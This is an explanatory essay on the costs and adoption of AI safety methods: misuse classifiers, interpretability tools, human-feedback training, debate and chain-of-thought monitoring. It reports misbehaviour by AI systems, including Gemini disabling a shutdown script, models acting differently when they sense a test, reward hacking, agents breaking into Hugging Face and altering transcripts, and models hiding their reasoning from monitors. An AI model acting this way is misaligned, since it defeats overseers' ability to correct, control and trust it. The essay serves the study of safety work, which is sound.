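OpenAI chose to use much more computation for one of its safeguards, an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as a language model that reads a written policy and a piece of content, then reasons step by step about whether the content breaks the policy. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation.

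That share is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 23.7%, which was a percentage of the computation the model needed without classifiers. If safety reasoning takes 16 of every 100 units of computation, it adds 19% to the 84 units used for everything else. OpenAI therefore accepted an increase in computation close to the one Anthropic worked hard to remove.

An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from thousands of labelled examples, so OpenAI has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. With Safety Reasoner, staff can edit the policy and apply it immediately. In the yearly cost formula, this raises c, the cost of each request, but reduces the cost of retraining. It also shortens the delay before a release, which is one of Leike's three alignment taxes. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of safety computation, then relaxes the policies as it learns how people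 use the product.

Even so, OpenAI does not run the tool on everything. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, Safety Reasoner reviews only the content that small, fast classifiers flag as relevant. These classifiers look for a topic, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm, so a biology student's homework may go to the more compute-intensive check at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs while the user is reading the answer, and OpenAI can still step in if the tool finds a problem. This avoids the delay but may let some harmful text through before OpenAI acts.

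In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the tool that anyone can download and run. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate. A company with a stable policy and plenty of labelled data may therefore do better with the older, cheaper method.

### Safeguards on the latest Claude models

By 2026, which models Anthropic could sell to the public depended on its classifiers. In June it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations. When Fable's safeguards trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. After a false alarm, the user therefore usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

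Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests, because the company had set them cautiously to release the model quickly. This rate is per session, and a session can contain many requests, while the earlier 0.05% was per request. If a typical session had 20 requests, 5% per session would equal about 0.26% per request, which is about five times the earlier figure rather than a hundred times. The safeguards also covered cybersecurity, where Google's results show how hard it is to separate harmful requests from ordinary work.

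The US government soon restricted the model's export because of a jailbreak. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure covers only that technique.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September update partly as a response to customer feedback on the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, the company kept a wider safety margin and expected to continue blocking some harmless work.

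Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, comparing their scores shows unusually clearly how much the safeguards reduce performance for users. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. By then, interrupting legitimate work had replaced computation as the main drawback of a misuse classifier.

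Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that strong cyber and biology safeguards allow Anthropic to offer Fable to all users, while organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos. In the lab's inequality, G, the gain from extra sales, then includes everything Anthropic earns from offering Fable to the general public.

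## Interpretability tools: which ones labs put to use

The activation probes in Anthropic's and Google's misuse safeguards detect only what engineers have trained them to detect. A probe for cyberattacks won't detect that a model has learned to cheat on its tests. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's internal workings more generally, so that people can discover problems they didn't know to look for. By December 2026 Anthropic was using several of their tools to audit models before release and had begun to build some into its live monitors.

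### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Much of the field's effort in 2023 and 2024 went into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They were meant to solve the problem that many neurons, the units that make up a network, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could read them.

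An SAE is a second, smaller network that attempts this separation. It takes h, the list of activations at one token, and converts it into a much longer list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the pattern of activations that feature i stands for, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the SAE to reduce

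L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of features above zero)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list, and the second penalises the SAE for every feature it uses. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, and an SAE has the features "dog" (1, 0), "question" (0, 1) and "question about a dog" (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 × dog + 4 × question, or as 5 × question about a dog. If λ, the penalty for each active feature, is 0.1, the total penalty is 0.2 for the first option and 0.1 for the second, so training favours the single, more specific feature. For the activation (3, 0.2), using "dog" alone leaves a squared error of 0.04, for a total loss of 0.14. Adding "question" removes the error but raises the loss to 0.2, so training favours leaving "question" out, even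 though it is weakly present in the activation.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were attractive because they need no labelled examples. If they worked, they would turn any activation into a short list of named concepts, which researchers could use to tell whether a model was lying or planning something harmful. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability research was on the right track.

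### Google DeepMind's comparison with a linear probe

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers could not check directly whether SAEs had found them. Instead, they mostly scored SAEs on how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations with a given number of features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later showed that this score can be very misleading. On artificial data with known true features, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

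In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared SAEs with a linear probe on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The training and test conditions differed on purpose:

| | Training | Test under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Four, including role play and a string of odd characters | Two others |
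| Harmless tasks wrapped around harmful-looking text | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage here. They thought a probe that used only a few meaningful features should pick up the concept of harm, while a probe on the raw activations might also learn accidental patterns in the training data.

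The results were the opposite. The linear probe had an AUC (the measure used earlier for deepfake detectors) of 1.0 in training and above 0.999 under the new conditions. A single SAE feature could not separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

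To find out why, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Performance fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 under the new conditions. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed for unfamiliar cases, as in the invented example above.

The probe's score was too close to perfect for any SAE to beat, so the test could only show whether SAEs could match it. The requests were also easier than the disguised cyberattack requests that Google's later probes often missed. Still, the SAEs did worse than the probe on a task the team had chosen partly because it seemed to suit SAEs.

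Running the SAEs took too little compute to be the obstacle. The team's larger SAEs had about 131,000 features, and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per layer, so computing every feature takes about 470 million multiplications per token, roughly 5% of what the model itself needs. A monitor that reads only 20 features needs about 72,000. But someone has to train the SAE first, which Smith and colleagues describe as a major up-front cost, and a linear probe doesn't need an SAE.

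The team gave SAE research lower priority, partly because other groups had found similar weaknesses when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a test much like the one that let weak models into Netflix Prize ensembles. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but the researchers could not consistently improve ensembles of ordinary methods by adding SAE probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that they had "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

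### Finding problems nobody has named

All these tests used concepts that researchers had already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that this explains most of the disagreement. SAEs may be poor at acting on known concepts but very good at discovering unknown ones. A probe needs labelled examples, which researchers can't provide for a problem they haven't thought of.

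Google DeepMind's own experiment supports this. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because all the questions in the researchers' data were harmless. The linear probe would presumably have learned this accidental pattern and done worse on new data if the SAE hadn't led the team to remove it. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, short of reading through the data. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports finding such patterns with simpler methods, so SAEs may be a convenient way to find them rather than the only one.

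Anthropic used SAEs in this exploratory way when it audited Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the audit, the features it examined included ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. When a model does something odd, an auditor can see which of these features are active without first guessing the explanation.

### The pragmatic programme

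The DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, turned its experience into general advice in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They had spent much of 2024 improving the scores of SAEs and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They now recommended a different order of work:

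1. **Choose a goal that matters for safety.** An example is finding out whether a model is secretly working against its developers.
2. **Choose a measurable task that stands in for the goal.** Success on it should convince a sceptic that the research has made progress. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would fail this requirement, however well it scored.
3. **Try the simplest methods first.** These include asking the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe, and steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations or subtracting one to change what the model does.
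4. **Develop something more complicated only if these fail,** and measure it against them.

The main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Jack Lindsey's interpretability team subtracted the activation pattern associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not outperform this simple form of steering, despite years of work on them.

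Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and test a different prompt, without looking inside the model. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

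### The case for deeper understanding

In a comment on the post, alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also worried that much of AI safety research no longer even tried to solve misalignment, though he thought the pragmatic programme was more principled than the work he mainly had in mind.

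Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some researchers to continue it. But they think researchers already favour it more than its results justify, because researchers enjoy it. Their main example, the work of Lindsey's team, doesn't fit their programme neatly. By their account, the team prefers to explore freely until it understands what is going on, and finds measurable tasks useful mostly as a final check.

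*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises another objection, which is that the pragmatic programme expects interpretability research to beat simpler methods on the same tasks, even though it requires resources that they don't. The research that survives is then the work that scored well, which may not be the work that produced the most understanding. That would matter if understanding had little practical value until researchers had much more of it. Anyone deciding what research to fund for the next decade has to consider this objection, though a lab choosing a monitor for this year's model can reasonably ignore it.

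Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on full understanding for the wrong reason. He helped find the original evidence for superposition and now believes he misread it. He attributes most of the seemingly muddled neurons in an old image model to flaws in the network's design. With ordinary improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined have one main job and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. If he is right, the problem SAEs were meant to solve mostly didn't exist, and researchers can study the neurons directly.

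Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For readable neurons to be a useful safeguard, someone would still have to show that reading them catches problems that a probe or the model's written reasoning would miss.

### Natural language autoencoders

SAE features still need an expert to interpret them. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that produces ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two language models that work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one token and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. If h is the original list, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training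 reduces the average of

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both started as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer at first wrote nonsense because it had never received activations as input, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of text that another Claude model had written. Then the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write the kinds that led to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learned at the same time.

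The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / V

where V is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The training on summaries produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code that looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

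The descriptions contain many false claims, and further training did not reduce them. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text given to the model, because nobody has a record of what the model was thinking to compare the other claims against.

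### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the new tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and checked the most important findings by other means.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When a reply was in Russian, for example, the descriptions showed that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

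The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had already worked out the answer and used that instead of the calculator's result. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the features that influence an answer, supported the explanation.

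**Unspoken suspicion of being tested.** In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined, and in the example the researchers show, its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure such suspicion more systematically, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any token referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The share of flagged responses fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic and rose when they steered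 the model towards thinking it was being tested.

These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model believed it was being tested. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test, because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. If a response has 4,000 tokens and the relevant passage has 40, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 60% chance of missing the passage.

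Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the tool with SAEs. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents then had to work out why the model behaved this way. With the new tool, they could find the cause without seeing the model's training data. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but did not reliably help agents find the cause. When agents could search the early training documents, which described the supposed flaws, a plain text search worked well and the new tool added nothing. A lab that has the relevant data should search it first, as Nanda's team would advise.

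### Audits before release and monitoring of live traffic

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains. Explaining a whole 1,000-token reply would therefore require about 500,000 tokens from a model as large as the original. Even in an audit, the researchers found it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Sampling 50 tokens per reply reduces this to 25,000 tokens. If generating a million tokens costs $25, an audit of 1,000 transcripts would cost about $625, a tiny expense compared with developing the model. A service that answers 10 million requests a day would spend $6.25 million a day on the same check.

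Mistakes are also easier to tolerate in an audit than in live monitoring. A researcher who reads a strange description can compare it with the transcript, rerun the model with a different prompt or look through the training data, as Anthropic did with the Russian replies. If a live monitor wrongly flagged 1% of those 10 million replies, nobody could investigate 100,000 cases a day that way.

| Tool | Must someone name the problem first? | Work per token examined | Where labs have used it |
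|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, and supply labelled examples | Almost none | Live misuse monitoring at Anthropic and Google |
| Steering | Yes | Almost none, but the model has to run again | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | About 5% of the model's own work, in the Gemma example | Audit of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Natural language autoencoder | No | About 500 tokens of writing | Audit of Claude Opus 4.6 |

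A lab can use a tool that takes a lot of compute to develop one that takes little. Once an audit has revealed a problem, engineers can collect examples of it and train a probe to detect it in live traffic. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says the probes are efficient enough to run in real time. Researchers are also making general tools that take less compute. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved J-lens, a tool that lists concepts a model is representing at each layer. The new version needs only one linear calculation per layer, though they describe the results as preliminary.

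On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). For years, its main aim had been to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. That had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was making good progress.

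He also gives reasons why labs need such tools sooner than they expected. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Reading a model's written reasoning takes little effort, so it has been a strong alternative to interpretability tools, as the Gemini shutdown case showed. That alternative becomes less useful if models write down less of their reasoning. Labs also have more incidents to explain, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic's team has helped investigate several.

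Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey warns that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Natural language autoencoders needed so much compute in May that monitors for live traffic would have to examine a small selection of tokens or use a method that needs much less.

Nanda had reached a similar view about interpretability in general. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he rejects an argument he once accepted, that only interpretability can be trusted because a deceptive model could easily fake its answers but not its internal states. He now thinks this argument holds other methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly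 understood.

Interpretability seems to have played little or no part in the investigation of the year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page METR report and found that it never used the words "activation" or "interpretability". OpenAI's own report didn't use them either. METR found that the agents had successfully altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a record of the model's internal states would have been a valuable check on them. But the investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

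In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

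## Other safety methods that labs have adopted or left unused

Misuse classifiers and interpretability tools both examine a model that already exists. Other safety methods change how a lab trains a model, mark the text the model writes, or limit what the model can do with the text it reads. Labs quickly made human feedback a standard part of training. They have mostly left debate between AI systems to researchers, although both methods were meant to teach models what people want.

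### Training on human feedback

A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with three more questions, because web pages often list questions together. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) to answer instead, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
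3. The main model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

For each pair of ranked answers, the second step reduces the loss

L = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is the sigmoid function that Anthropic's probes also use. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, it is 1.31.

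The third step increases the average of

r − β ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the model now gives to its answer, q is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Without the penalty, the model could learn to write strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, much as Booking.com's model learned to recommend near-identical hotels.

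Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people comparing answers to prompts from OpenAI's users significantly preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The smaller model needs less than a hundredth of the computation per token, so OpenAI could offer answers people liked better at a much lower cost. The comparison measured which answers people liked, and a small model still has less knowledge than a large one. Leike also notes that the comparison left out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

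The performance tax was small. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3, so most of Leike's estimated development tax of 5% to 20% must have been people's time. The nine months the first version took were a more serious drawback, but customers could see the resulting improvement. *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT* (Zhou, 2026) credits the training pipeline with making ChatGPT so much better than GPT-3.

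Training on human feedback rewards what people like, so it can reward flattery. In 2023, Anthropic found that AI assistants often gave inaccurate answers that appealed to users, and that human feedback contributed to this. A product test that asks users which answer they prefer would count some of those answers as improvements.

### Simpler and cheaper feedback

Reinforcement learning is difficult to run. A lab typically keeps four large models in memory during the third step, and small changes in settings can ruin the result. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from the formulas above. The best possible outcome of the third step gives each answer the probability

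p = q × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β ln(p/q) + β ln Z. Since Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the loss for the reward model becomes

L = −ln σ(β ln(p₁/q₁) − β ln(p₂/q₂))

This loss contains only the model's probabilities, before and after training, for the preferred answer (p₁, q₁) and the rejected one (p₂, q₂). A lab can therefore train the model directly on people's choices with two models in memory. Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The drawback is that basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning scores new answers the model writes during training.

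In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then uses the same principles to choose the better of two answers, and this AI feedback replaces rankings by human contractors. If a contractor's comparison costs $1 and a model's costs one cent, 100,000 comparisons cost $1,000 instead of $100,000, and they take hours instead of weeks. The lab can also state its values openly in the principles, whereas a reward model has to learn them from thousands of individual choices.

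In May 2026, Anthropic described a further stage that teaches a model the content of its written specification before the usual alignment training. This stage helped the alignment training carry over better to new situations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full details of how they train their current models, so outsiders can't tell how much each relies on people, AI feedback or DPO.

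### Debate between AI systems

Human feedback stops working when people can't tell which answer is better. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue over the answer in front of a human judge. The judge's verdict would be the reward, and they hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to check only one invoice. The first system states the total for each half of the pile. The second picks the half whose total it disputes, and the first must split that half the same way. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. If the first system's original total was wrong, at least one of the two figures it gives in each round must also be wrong, so an honest opponent can always find the error.

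Many real arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules under which an honest debater can win without finding the exact flaw. Their proof assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of many smaller claims, and nobody knows how often that holds for the questions labs care about.

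The experiments are encouraging but limited. In the 2018 paper, a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed COVID-19 claims about 10% more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue than after hearing one.

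Those judges did not face a much more capable opponent. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time. When the system was rated 400 points above its overseer, oversight succeeded in 52% of debates, compared with 9% to 14% in three other games. Debate clearly helped the weaker side, but it still failed about half the time, so other safeguards would need to back it up.

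If a lab used debate only in training, users' requests would cost no more to answer, but the development tax would be much larger. If a contractor needs 20 minutes to judge a debate and two minutes to compare two answers, 100,000 verdicts take about 33,000 hours instead of 3,300. At $30 an hour, that is $1 million instead of $100,000. A leading lab could easily afford this if debate produced a better model, but published experiments mostly test whether debate helps a judge. They seldom test whether training on the verdicts improves a model people use.

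Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that debate was too early in its development to help with deployed systems. There is still no public evidence that any lab uses debate to train its products. The summaries on Anthropic's list of alignment publications up to July 2026 do not mention it, though they describe other work on the same problem. In one such project, AI agents devised ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision and did better than human researchers.

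OpenAI adopted part of the debate method. In 2024 it trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code, and found that people reviewing code with its help did better than people without it 60% of the time. The company said it was starting to use such models in its process for rating answers. A single critic takes fewer resources than a debate, but there is no opposing model to point out the critic's mistakes.

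### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as a typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning used to plan them.

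OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors reading a model's chain of thought did far better than monitors reading only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI scores monitors using g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad behaviour caught by the share of good behaviour passed. A monitor that catches 80% and passes 95% scores 0.76, and one that flags everything scores 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that others could make the same measurements.

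Reading this text is also cheap. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning at $25 per million, the reasoning costs 50 cents. A smaller model that reads it at $1 per million adds two cents, a performance tax of 4%. Building the monitor takes little time, because a lab can start by giving an existing model written instructions.

The larger burden is what a lab must avoid doing during training. If it penalises a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, the model can escape the penalty by no longer cheating or just no longer mentioning it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, warns that less direct pressure may have the same effect. Training a model to give attractive final answers can also change its reasoning, since the same parts of the network produce both. Even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks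 could, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice.

Labs have found this rule hard to keep. OpenAI discovered that some of the models it used to score training attempts could read the reasoning, and Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI argued that its mistake probably did little harm, because reading the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores and the trained models remained about as easy to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the discovery would otherwise have caused.

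The remaining concern is that a model could learn to leave out rare admissions of harmful goals while its general monitorability score stayed the same. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scoring applied to 1.5% of training attempts. If the model admitted to a harmful goal in 0.1% of those, and received a lower score only then, that would be 15 attempts in a million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error). Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind at about 3%. It couldn't narrow the estimate, partly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret.

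OpenAI found its mistake after it built a system that automatically detects such scoring and scanned earlier training runs with it. The system may also prevent a repeat. But Redwood warns against focusing on this one rule, because a model can also learn uninformative reasoning by training on the outputs of older models.

Ordinary progress may damage chain-of-thought monitoring more than accidents do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as base models reached lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, and some changes to network architecture had the same effect.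 Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. The researchers call both signs imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

A lab loses little by forbidding its staff to score reasoning text, but it can't easily forgo lower perplexity, because lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, therefore asks every leading lab to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Drawing on AISI's own pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster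 than the institute had expected.

The issue became public in September 2026, when safety researchers noticed that OpenAI's Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the position paper asking developers to measure and report how much reasoning stays visible. Under an EU code of practice, developers file such reports with the Commission's AI Office. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes what labs should disclose. It divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and gives an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen together, the earliest broken condition in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

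Labs might also be able to train models to reason more openly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. For example, if a reader would otherwise think two answers equally likely, reasoning that shows which one the model will give provides one bit of information. The method uses no monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. It helped in all three cases where the starting model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It is still unknown whether it would work on a leading lab's largest models, and how much it would reduce their abilities.

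OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had so far relied partly on monitoring chains of thought, and that monitorability was central to its safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough. By December, according to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to move beyond the method. It was easy to adopt, but it may stop working for reasons that have little to do with its cost.

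### Text watermarking

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which lets a detector recognise the text later. Like the safeguards in the lab's inequality, it mainly benefits outsiders, such as teachers and readers, and some of the lab's customers would rather not have it.

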